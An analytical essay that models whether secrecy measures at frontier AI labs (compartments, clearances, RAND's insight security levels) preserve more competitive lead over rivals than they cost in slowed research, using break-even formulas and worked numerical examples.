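# Does secrecy at a frontier AI lab preserve more lead than it costs? A break-even calculation

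## What secrecy at an AI lab protects and what it costs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Until a few years ago, these labs published most of what they found. They now publish much less, and some people want them to go further by limiting which employees know the important methods, vetting those employees, and keeping teams apart. These measures keep rivals from learning or stealing some of what a lab knows, but they also slow research, because people who cannot talk freely repeat each other's work and miss each other's mistakes. It is not obvious whether they increase or reduce a leading lab's lead overall.

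### What a rival would want

AI models are built from three main inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power comes from physical chips, which can't be copied through a leak, but nearly everything else of value in a lab is information. The finished product is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards. Labs also hold curated training data and internal tools, including unreleased AI models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) singles out the unreleased models as targets, because a thief who waits for the public version gets something months old.

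Then there are algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, includes training methods and designs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It also includes methods for improving a model after its main training run, and for running a finished model faster or getting better answers from it.

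The large size of model weights helps a lab defend them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief must either move the file very slowly or produce a burst of traffic that sets off an alarm.

An insight is harder to guard. Anthropic's chief executive spoke in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The same idea may be in a code repository, a slide deck and a chat thread, and be known to forty people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to guard. Specialists at their workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

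Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit a thief differently. Weights provide a working model immediately, but only that model, which becomes outdated. An insight isn't a working model, but it improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that weights are of modest value to a rival until a model can do AI research. They then become enormously valuable, because the rival could set copies to work on its own research the same day. He concludes that insights are worth guarding years earlier, while labs are still working out how to build such a model.

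A lab can protect weights largely by engineering its servers. To protect insights it has to restrict people, and those restrictions are likely to cause most of the harm to research. It can use compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information needed for their own work, and clearance, which requires people to pass formal vetting before seeing protected information. RAND's five grades of protection use progressively more of both. Aschenbrenner thought insights could feasibly be protected because probably only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, even though thousands had access to the most important secrets. The RAND report notes that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which strict compartments are designed to prevent.

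### Leakage and independent discovery

Leakage here covers every route by which the leader's work reaches a rival, legal or not. Much of it happens through ordinary professional life, including gossip. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) names the movement of staff and interns between employers as an important way for ideas to spread, alongside papers and conference talks. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone on the author list of Google's Gemini paper offering a senior job.

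Distillation lets a competitor learn from a lab's model through the product itself. Microsoft (2026) defines it as using one model's outputs to help train or improve another, and stresses that developers routinely do this legitimately. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses the term "distillation attack" for the contested version, in which a lab opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest a competitor's outputs in bulk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 such accounts. Vetting employees does not prevent this, because the outputs are taken through customer accounts.

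Labs also lose secrets to hacking and spying. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Around the same time, according to a US indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, a Google employee copied AI files into a notes application, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account without being detected immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 methods of attack, and the participants in their workshop worried most about the human ones, including employees who accidentally give away information.

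Leakage is different from independent discovery, where a rival finds the same thing by its own effort. Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery, which limits how much lead any single leak can erase. If a rival would have found a technique independently in five months, leaking it today shortens the leader's lead on that technique by at most about five months. The RAND paper treats this as part of an insight's shelf life, which it predicts will vary from weeks to years.

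The nuclear precedents are mixed on how much secrecy protects a lead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. Secrecy mattered more in a case that Aschenbrenner retells from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could work as a reactor moderator. The German project could in principle have discovered this independently, but a German physicist had measured the same quantity wrongly. With nothing to check the result against, the project turned to heavy water and did not recover.

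For AI, the expectation of rediscovery seems reasonable, at least over several years. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that DeepSeek built its research team from homegrown talent, and predicts that China will eventually reach advanced AI regardless of what others withhold. A released product also shows competitors that something is possible, which is often a large part of what they need to know. RAND gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders could notice the idea and reconstruct it, and a lab could hide it only by not selling the product.

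### Why the unit is months

A lead is the number of months a rival takes to reach a given capability, called the milestone, after the leader has reached it. The default milestone is AI that can do nearly all AI research itself, because whoever has such a model can use it to develop the next one, and a modest head start may then matter a great deal.

Months can measure both the benefit of secrecy and the delay it causes. Computing power measures only the benefit. Aschenbrenner often used it to measure insights, and thought the secrets on the way to human-level AI could be worth a cluster ten to a hundred times larger. Converting such a gain into months requires choosing a rate of progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a stolen trick that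 halves the requirement is worth about eight months of algorithmic progress. But labs have also been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year. Measured against the combined growth, the same trick is worth only about three months.

People want a lead for the extra months it gives them. Bostrom imagined a developer who needs six more months to build and test a means of control after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a nine-month lead can take that time and still be first, but one with a two-month lead probably cannot, and a less careful competitor gets there instead. Aschenbrenner made the same point by contrasting a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months.

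A lab's lead over its domestic competitors is a commercial matter, separate from America's lead over China. An engineer who moves from one American lab to another can shrink the lab's lead without changing the national one. The national lead is the gap between the leading American lab and the leading Chinese one, which Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts at several months or more.

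Secrecy can lengthen a lab's lead over Chinese competitors while shortening its lead over American ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab A is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one, and that leaks to China would cut the nine months to five. A security programme would stop those leaks but delay A by two months, without affecting other labs' timetables. A's lead over the Chinese lab would then be seven months instead of five, but its lead over the American lab would fall from three months to one. A government would want the programme, though A's shareholders might well not.

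The national lead also depends on whichever American lab arrives first. If the programme had delayed A by five months, the other American lab would have overtaken it, and the country would have lost only three months of lead to the delay (assuming the second lab does not leak either).

### The case for locking down and the case against

In 1939, soon after fission was discovered, Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists to stop publishing, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner takes Szilard's side for AI research. He argues that American labs are now working out the methods that will produce human-level AI, and that they guard them about as well as a start-up guards its office. In his view, Chinese intelligence has hardly begun trying to steal them in earnest. When it does, he expects it to take the methods and later the model weights, so that years of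 American investment will have gone to building China's AI.

The argument for accepting the friction of security is that even if it made every American lab 10% slower, the country's lead would still grow at 90% of full speed, whereas without security the other side would get everything at once and there would be no lead. A single lab may still refuse, since it would slow down and its competitors would not. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A further argument is that the government will eventually impose a crackdown, and a lab that has tightened security gradually will be disrupted less than one that has to do it all in an emergency. As evidence that labs can keep secrets, Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which hold on to their advantage even though a defector could give away their methods in an hour.

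Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. When that window closed in mid-2026, Chinese labs were still slightly behind. Either heavy leakage or capable people catching up by their own efforts could explain how close they were, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the breakthroughs leaked.

The strongest argument against secrecy is that it slows the leader more than the follower. Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, granted that openness also strengthens adversaries, but argued that the open side still gains more. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a later commentary, argues that a secret project cuts itself off from outside critics, so whoever has the most influence wins its internal disputes, and waste goes unnoticed. Bostrom adds that openness reduces duplicated effort, and that the most able young researchers prefer employers who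 let them publish. The follower has none of these problems. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complained in remarks reposted by MEXC that American scientists had stopped talking to one another while Chinese labs released work for others to build on.

Secrets may also get out despite a lab's efforts to keep them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing models would only handicap the United States, because China's spies are too good to be kept out. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he still acts on it. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta plans to release the weights of the most advanced model it has on the market.

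This case has weak points. Kantrowitz offered few examples, and private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. A reader replying to the commentary observed that agencies such as the NSA have worked in secret for decades with no clear sign of steady decline. Much depends on whether the cost of secrecy stays constant or grows over time. Kantrowitz thought it grows, so he allowed that secrecy can work well in a short emergency. A lab that expects to reach the milestone in two or three years might fairly claim to be in one. Chinese labs are also not reliably open. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that they seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary.

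What is striking is how little the two camps dispute about direction. In the RAND workshop, the experts who pressed for strong security did not generally deny that it is costly, and those who dwelt on the cost did not generally deny the need. They differed over whether the one was worth the other, and that is a question of amounts. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% with nothing settles it only if leaks really take everything and security really stops them. A 10% slowdown over what would have been two years of work delays the leader by a little under three months. Whether that is a good price depends on five quantities:

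- The remaining research time is the number of months the leader would need to reach the milestone at full speed. The longer it is, the more a given slowdown costs.
- The slowdown is the fraction by which secrecy measures reduce the leader's research speed.
- The leakage loss is the number of months of lead that leaks and theft would erase by the milestone if the lab did nothing more to stop them. What the rival would have discovered anyway does not count.
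- The preventable share is the fraction of the leakage loss that a given set of measures would stop. Zuckerberg's argument amounts to saying that it is close to zero.
- The follower share is the fraction of any delay to the leader that also delays the rival, because the rival builds on the leader's work. A rival that mostly copies has to wait when the leader slows down, and the leader then loses less ground than the calendar suggests.

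## Write down the break-even condition

The calculation assumes one leader and one rival. T is the remaining research time, s is the slowdown, K is the leakage loss, and p is the preventable share. Secrecy measures delay the rival's arrival by pK months, which increases the lead by the same amount.

The measures also leave the leader working at 1 − s of full speed, so T months of work take T/(1 − s) months. The delay is the difference:

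delay = T/(1 − s) − T = T·s/(1 − s)

Secrecy lengthens the lead if the delay is smaller than the saving:

T·s/(1 − s) < pK

Setting the two sides equal and solving for s gives the break-even slowdown:

break-even slowdown = pK/(T + pK)

At that slowdown, the leader takes T + pK months to do T months of work, so it loses pK months, exactly as many as the rival does. The lead that the leader would have had with no leaks isn't in the formula because it is the same with or without the measures. That lead only sets an upper limit on K, since leaks alone can let a rival catch up but not pull ahead.

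The table gives the break-even slowdown for some illustrative values.

| Remaining research time (T) | Secrecy saves 1 month (pK = 1) | Secrecy saves 3 months (pK = 3) | Secrecy saves 6 months (pK = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| 12 months | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| 24 months | 4% | 11% | 20% |

If secrecy measures save three months of lead, a lab two years from the milestone breaks even when they slow its research by 11%. A lab six months from the milestone breaks even when they slow it by a third.

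Dividing the saving by the remaining time gives a good estimate of the break-even slowdown only when the slowdown is small, because the delay grows faster than the slowdown does. Work that would take 24 months at full speed takes 2.7 months longer with a 10% slowdown, 6 months longer with a 20% slowdown, and 24 months longer with a 50% slowdown.

The formula also quantifies Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% with nothing. In Situational Awareness, he expected American labs to be years ahead by default, provided they kept their secrets. If leaks would erase a two-year lead and security would save all of it, the break-even slowdown for a lab with 24 months to go is 50%, so a 10% slowdown loses much less lead than security saves. If security would save only two months, the break-even slowdown is just under 8%, and a 10% slowdown loses more lead than security saves.

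Each column of the table holds the saving fixed as the remaining time grows, which can mislead because a longer project also gives leaks longer to accumulate. If the leakage loss and the saving both double when the remaining time doubles, the break-even slowdown stays the same. For example, it is 20% for a saving of 3 months in 12 and for a saving of 6 months in 24.

Security comes in layers, and a lab should test each layer separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether any of their five levels is worth the trade-offs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 24 months to go and a leakage loss of 6 months. A light package slows research by 3% and stops 40% of the loss. It costs 0.7 months and saves 2.4. A strict package slows research by 10% and stops 60%. It costs 2.7 months and saves 3.6, so it passes the break-even test, but it leaves the lab with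 less lead than the light one. Moving from light to strict saves another 1.2 months and costs another 1.9. In general, a stricter package (s₂, p₂) is worth adding to a lighter one (s₁, p₁) only if

T·[s₂/(1 − s₂) − s₁/(1 − s₁)] < (p₂ − p₁)·K

This calculation assumes that the slowdown and the leader's full speed are both constant, which is wrong if AI is accelerating its own development. It also treats p as a share of the months lost, so measures that stop half of all incidents may prevent much more or less than half of the loss. The most doubtful assumption is that the rival's timetable doesn't depend on how fast the leader moves.

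### A rival that waits for the leader

With a follower share of f, only the remaining 1 − f of the leader's delay comes off the lead. The condition becomes

(1 − f)·T·s/(1 − s) < pK

and the break-even slowdown rises to pK/((1 − f)·T + pK). With 24 months to go, a saving of 3 months and a follower share of 0.5, it rises from 11% to 20%. The correction works as if the remaining research time were shorter, so the 12-month row of the table also serves for a 24-month project whose rival absorbs half of every delay.

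In the extreme case, the rival only copies and the follower share f is 1. The rival loses every month the leader loses, so the slowdown doesn't shorten the lead. Any measure that stops even some leaks then lengthens the lead, however badly it damages research. But the milestone still arrives later, and other labs may get there first. A copier also has good reason to start its own research once there is little left to copy, so a follower share that holds for a 5% slowdown may not hold for a 50% one.

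*America First*, a 2026 post on whether the United States could slow AI development alone, points out that two common views about China are in tension. One is that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down, and the other is that Chinese models have advanced by copying American ones. If Chinese labs depend that heavily on American models, slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too. The post identifies a missing statistic, the proportion of any non-American release that derives from public American models. That proportion would be a useful guide to f, but for now people are guessing at it.

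The most usable guess is in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for regulating the speed of American AI development. It puts America's raw lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. At the six-month midpoint, a twelve-month American delay would shorten the lead by six months, which implies a follower share of 0.5. A four-month lead implies 0.67, and an eight-month lead implies 0.33.

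A halt is an unusual kind of delay, though, because its effect on the rival builds up gradually. When the leader first stops, the rival hardly slows, since it can still learn from the whole backlog of the leader's work. As that backlog runs out, the rival slows to the pace of its own research. The 0.5 is an average over that year. A lab only a few months from the milestone should use a low follower share, because its rival will spend most of those months absorbing work the leader had already done.

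There is also a serious argument that the follower share is low at any horizon. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not severely hamper them. On this account, they train on American outputs mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts to write worked solutions, as American labs do, and China has plenty of such experts. The borrowed data mostly provides a starting point, and the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek showed with an early version of its R1 model that this can work without any borrowed starting examples, though less efficiently.

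This seems right about distillation, and it shows that f depends on what the rival would do if the supply stopped. The share of its present progress that it borrows could be much higher than f. Rivals also learn from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A rival that waits for such demonstrations has a follower share above zero even if it never steals or distills anything.

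### A steady flow of leaks

The calculation so far treats leakage as a one-time loss of K months. Gossip, staff moves and distillation are closer to a steady flow, which grows with the leader's lead because the rival has more to learn. To capture this, the model should have the rival do its own research and also close a fixed fraction of the gap each month through leaks.

Economists have used models like this since 1966, when Nelson and Phelps proposed one for the spread of technology. The closest published version for AI is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how long two countries could sustain an agreement to pause. Gan's model doesn't include how much security slows the leader, but that is easy to add.

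Measure capability in units of what the leader achieves in one month at full speed. The leader then moves at speed 1. The rival's own research moves at speed r, and leaks close a fraction d of the capability gap each month. The gap changes each month by

1 − r − d·gap

The gap settles at (1 − r)/d, where its rate of change is zero. If the rival's own research runs at 80% of the leader's speed and leaks close 5% of the gap each month, the gap settles at 0.2/0.05, or 4 units. From then on, the rival moves as fast as the leader, with 80% of its speed coming from its own work and 20% from leaks.

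Now add secrecy. The leader's speed falls to 1 − s, and leaks close only (1 − p)·d of the gap each month, so the gap settles at

(1 − s − r)/((1 − p)·d)

This is larger than the old gap only if

s < p(1 − r)

A rival that is keeping pace with the leader gets a fraction 1 − r of its speed from leaks, so stopping a share p of them slows it by a fraction p(1 − r). Secrecy widens the gap if it slows the leader by less than that. With r at 0.8 and p at 0.5, the break-even slowdown is 10%. This figure doesn't depend on the remaining research time or the leak rate d.

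The lead in months has a slightly different limit. To turn the capability gap into months, divide it by the speed at which both sides are now moving, which is 1 − s. Requiring that lead to be longer than before gives

s < p(1 − r)/(r + p(1 − r))

or 11% in the same example. The limits differ because everyone takes longer to cover the same ground when the leader is slower. At a 10% slowdown the gap is still 4 units, but the rival now covers 0.9 units a month and needs 4.4 months to reach the leader's present position instead of 4. Between 10% and 11%, secrecy leaves the leader ahead by less capability and by more time. A lab that wants the lead in order to test its safeguards should care about the months. A government worried about what the other side could do on a given day should probably care about the capability gap.

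For measures that stop half of the leaks, the answer depends enormously on how much the rival could do alone.

| Rival's own research speed, relative to the leader's (r) | Largest slowdown that still widens the capability gap | Largest slowdown that still lengthens the lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

A pure copier has r = 0, and its lead limit is 100% for any useful measure. This agrees with the result for f = 1, because a pure copier's distance behind in months depends only on how quickly it copies. At the other extreme, where a rival would keep pace unaided, secrecy loses lead without preserving any.

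Gan infers how much the follower depends on the leader from the AI Futures Project's guesses. With a catch-up time of a year, a lead of four, six or eight months implies that 94%, 80% or 58% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If secrecy could stop half of that flow, it would widen the capability gap at any slowdown below 47%, 40% or 29%. These limits are generous, but they come from a model fitted to one group's judgment. If the argument about distillation also holds for the other routes, r is much nearer to 1 and the limit may be a few per cent.

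A leader can also slow down so much that no amount of secrecy helps. Gan shows that the follower eventually overtakes any leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research. If r is 0.8 and the leader slows down by more than 20%, the follower eventually overtakes it even if nothing leaks, unless the leader reaches the milestone first.

The settled gap may also take a long time to reach. In the 5% example, secrecy that stopped half of the leaks without slowing the leader would eventually double the gap from 4 units to 8. After 24 months the gap would have reached only 5.8, partly because the remaining leaks carry more as the gap widens. If the gap has already settled when the measures begin, it still grows at every date from the start if s is below p(1 − r), and shrinks if s is above it. If the gap hasn't settled, the leader can compare the s units of progress that secrecy gives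 up in the coming month with the p·d·gap units it stops from leaking.

If leaks close a fixed fraction of the gap, as assumed here, the gap always stabilises eventually, because a rival learns more the further behind it falls. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared this assumption with an alternative in which learning becomes harder when the leader is too far ahead, so a weak follower can fall behind without limit. They tested both on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favoured the alternative. Under that model, 27 countries had too little schooling to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind.

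For a lab, this would make secrecy more valuable near the tipping point. Suppose the rival's own research runs at 80% of the leader's speed and leaks can add at most another 30%. The rival can keep up, because it needs only 20%. If secrecy halves the leaks, they add at most 15%, and the rival falls further behind every month as long as secrecy slows the leader by less than 5%. This might describe a lab with so few chips that it can't put new methods into practice. It probably doesn't describe the leading Chinese labs, which are months behind and have the expertise to use what they learn.

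### A single theft of weights

A theft of model weights is a single event that may never happen, so it is natural to multiply its probability by the lead it would remove. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the West's leading AI efforts, similarly argues that better security effectively increases America's lead over China, because we can discount the lead less for the chance of theft.

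Suppose a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, and security cuts the chance of a theft before the milestone from 30% to 10%. The expected saving is 20% of eight months, or 1.6 months, which replaces pK in the break-even formula. This justifies a slowdown of up to 6% with 24 months to go, or 21% with 6 months. If the stolen model would soon be out of date, the theft removes less lead and the saving shrinks in proportion.

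A thief can take only the lead that leaks have left, so a lab facing both can't calculate the two savings separately and add them. Suppose the lead would be 12 months with no leaks, steady leakage takes 4 of them, and there is a 30% chance of a theft that takes the rest. The expected lead is 70% of 8 months, or 5.6. If secrecy halves the leakage and cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead is 90% of 10 months, or 9, before counting any delay secrecy causes. The measures therefore save 3.4 months. Adding the savings separately would overstate this as 4.4 months, with 2 from reduced leakage and 2.4 from a 20-point drop in the chance of losing all 12.

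Expected lead is a poor guide when the leader needs a particular amount of time. Bostrom's developer, for example, needs six extra months to build and test a means of control. With an eight-month lead and a 30% chance of theft, it has a 70% chance of getting those six months. Measures that cut the chance of theft to 10% but shorten the lead by two months would raise this to 90%, even though the expected lead would fall slightly, from 5.6 months to 5.4. Measures that shorten the lead by three months would leave five at best, so the developer would never have enough time.

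The estimated probability of theft after the measures should also account for how attackers would respond to them. Forethought expects that a single merged project would be harder to steal from but would motivate stronger and perhaps earlier attacks, and is unsure which effect would be larger. A lab that visibly tightens its security might provoke a similar but milder response.

Delay may reduce the loss from theft if the lab uses the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project argues that racing to superhuman AI with today's defences could give China the same capabilities immediately afterwards, so slowing down while rapidly improving security might produce a larger lead. K would then fall as the delay grows, and counting the whole delay as lost lead would overstate how much lead secrecy sacrifices.

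### Choosing a version and keeping the inputs consistent

The basic condition, with a follower share near zero, is probably good enough for a lab that is within about a year of the milestone and wants to protect a known set of secrets. Over two years or more, the rival's dependence on the leader matters too much to leave out. The follower correction suits a case where someone has estimated the leakage loss directly, perhaps by listing the lab's main insights and judging how long each would stay secret. The steady-flow model suits a case where there is no such list but there is some evidence about how fast the rival could move alone. Theft of weights needs its own probability in all of these cases.

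The values of f, r and K should be estimated together, because all three depend on how much the rival relies on the leader. If leaks supply 1 − r of the rival's speed, they erase about (1 − r)·T months of lead over T months, so K ≈ (1 − r)·T. For a rival that stays a fixed number of months behind, the follower share f is 1 − r, because a leader working at 90% speed produces 90% as much to leak each month, and the part of the rival's progress that comes from leaks also falls by 10%. Putting these values of K and f into the corrected break-even formula gives p(1 − r)/(r + p(1 − r)), the same limit as the steady-flow model gives for the lead in months.

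In all three, r has to be the rival's speed if the leaks stopped, after it had hired its own experts and redone the missing work. A rival may get 50% of its current progress from American labs and still be able to move at 90% of their speed without the leaks. Using the 50% figure would make secrecy look far more valuable than it is.

Inconsistent assumptions about how much the rival depends on the leader can easily make the break-even slowdown too high or too low. Suppose a rival could manage half of the leader's speed alone, the leader has 24 months to go, and secrecy would stop half of the leaks. The leakage loss, K, is then 12 months, and secrecy saves 6. The break-even slowdown is 33% if both sides of the calculation allow for the rival's dependence, but 20% if we keep the 12-month loss and treat the rival's timetable as independent. An opponent of secrecy might say that Chinese labs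 hardly need American secrets, so K is 2 months, and that China will race ahead if America slows down. Those claims are at least consistent, and they put the break-even slowdown at about 4%. A supporter who answers that China only copies, and so can't race ahead, has to raise K along with f.

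## Estimate how much secrecy slows the lab's research

The break-even slowdown is the most research speed a lab can give up before secrecy reduces its lead overall. To tell whether secrecy would exceed that limit, the lab needs an estimate of s, the speed it would actually lose, and no AI lab seems to have published one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues detail what a lab would have to do at each of their five insight security levels, but they describe the burden in words and give no percentage. A lab can instead build an estimate from its parts, such as days spent waiting and researchers lost, and then check it against the few historical cases in which someone quantified the delay.

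### What a lab has to do at each level

The levels are cumulative, and ISL1 is little more than ordinary corporate security, such as two-step logins and software that monitors laptops for intruders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the higher levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how well another team's training recipe works with different mixes of data. At ISL1, she opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe.

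At ISL2, sensitive research goes only to the teams that need it, and managers enforce this through habit and judgment. When Dr. Chen needs another team's research, she asks her manager, who asks that team's lead, who sends a summary. The lab also encrypts its devices, approves browser extensions one by one and trains staff to expect attempts to get secrets out of them. The RAND team considers the burden of these measures minimal and thinks many labs may already work this way.

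ISL3 turns the habits into formal compartments. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of people allowed in, its own non-disclosure agreement and software that logs whatever crosses its boundary. Researchers can't use their own laptops or, with rare exceptions, USB drives, and the lab reviews outside code before anyone builds on it. Dr. Chen now waits for the compartment's owner to approve her request, and for a researcher inside to write a version that leaves out the techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints at this level, but no worse than those defence contractors already accept.

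ISL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading foreign intelligence agencies. The lab runs its most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, and bans Wi-Fi and personal phones from secure areas. Developers can't use AI code assistants that send data to an outside company. Staff need approval to travel abroad, can work remotely only from approved fixed sites, and are searched when they leave a secure workspace. Two people have to approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden marker, and software restricts where she can save anything she derives from it.

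ISL5 is meant to protect against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Access requires a clearance from a single country's vetting system, so an American lab could not routinely share protected insights with foreign nationals on its own staff. Nobody can work on these insights remotely or belong to two of the top compartments, and some staff might have to live on site. Dr. Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. These rules have no exceptions, even when systems are down.

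The RAND team thinks ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how a lab operates. Even from ISL2 onwards, Dr. Chen gets an answer to the question she asked but can't read the recipe and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about.

### Who judged the burden

The levels rest partly on the opinions of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each defence would work, but did not rate effects on research speed. Most of the participants worked in security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one with expertise in AI research. The group could therefore judge defences against spying much better than the effects of compartments on experiments.

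The experts disagreed over whether strong security is worth the lost productivity, and they split by profession over physical measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

The dispute over physical measures probably matters little for s. Shielded rooms are expensive and take years to build, but researchers can think in them about as well as anywhere else. The slowdown comes mainly from rules about who may talk to whom, and with what tools. Some of it may be avoidable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for "productivity-optimised" security standards for AI data centres, which makes sense only if some ways of providing the same protection slow work less than others.

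### How research slows down

The time lost to approvals is the easiest to see. Dr. Chen waits, and a researcher on the other team stops work to write a summary for her. The lab loses little if she has other useful work in the meantime, but it loses the whole wait if her next experiment depends on the answer.

Compartments also make people repeat work and miss ideas. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for officials who classify information for the US Department of Energy, describes how ideas normally enter a laboratory through "gatekeepers", well-connected people who hear things outside and tell their colleagues. Classified research seems to lack gatekeepers. Information moves mostly in written reports, and need-to-know rules can stop two people with the same clearance from discussing a problem. Mistakes also go uncorrected for longer because fewer people can criticize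 the work. The chapter's example is the British navy, which in 1912 and 1913 chose an inferior system for controlling its guns under secrecy and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

Some help comes from competitors. The same chapter describes Eric von Hippel's research on engineers at rival firms, who sometimes solve each other's technical problems if the help isn't crucial and they can expect a favour in return. A lab that stops its researchers from talking to outsiders gives up whatever they would have learned in exchange.

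The slowdown from restricted tools is harder to estimate. On an air-gapped network, a researcher can't simply download an open-source package or look up an error message online. The ban on outside AI assistants would severely hamper a company that depends on another firm's model, but a frontier lab can run its own model inside the secure network. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to most of the code could reveal one compartment's secrets to another. The lab might have to give each compartment an assistant that can access only that compartment's work, which would make the assistants less useful for problems that span several teams.

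Finally, the lab loses people who won't qualify for a clearance or won't want the job. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, complained that many scientists stayed away because they expected to do only classified work and not to publish. A Defense Department report in 1970 found that highly classified laboratories were having increasing trouble recruiting "the most brilliant and capable minds". The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi hesitated to join the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because they thought a military environment was bad for research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's leaders had to promise in writing that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943, and it never became military.

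This evidence may not transfer well to AI. A physicist who turned down a weapons laboratory could go to a university and publish, whereas an AI researcher's best alternative is often another company that also keeps its methods secret. But that company may be in the same city and have looser rules, which would make leaving easier.

### Turn the delays into a percentage

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab's researchers take ten days to design an experiment, run it and study the result. If secrecy adds one day of approvals, each experiment takes 11 days, and the lab completes 10/11 as many in the same time, a slowdown of about 9%.

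Suppose vetting reduces the lab's research staff by 20%. Output probably falls by less than 20%, because researchers' work overlaps and they compete for the same chips. If output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, which is a common simplification, the remaining 80% produce √0.8, or about 89%, of the earlier output, so research slows by about 11%.

To combine the two, multiply the speeds that remain:

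1 − s = (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.81

The combined slowdown is about 19%, slightly less than the sum of the separate slowdowns, because the approvals delay only the researchers who are still there. Further costs can go into the same product if they are roughly independent and no delay is counted twice.

The share of researchers lost is very uncertain. American AI labs hire heavily from abroad, so a rule that admitted only cleared citizens could exclude far more than 20%. The estimated slowdown also depends on the square-root assumption.

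| Researchers lost | Slowdown if output varies with the square root of staff | Slowdown if output is proportional to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 40% | 23% | 40% |
| 60% | 37% | 60% |

Both columns treat the lost researchers as average. If the people who leave are the ones with the best outside offers, as the 1970 report suggests, the lab should count the share of good ideas it loses instead of the share of staff. The lab might exempt a few people it can't do without, which would reduce the loss but weaken the protection.

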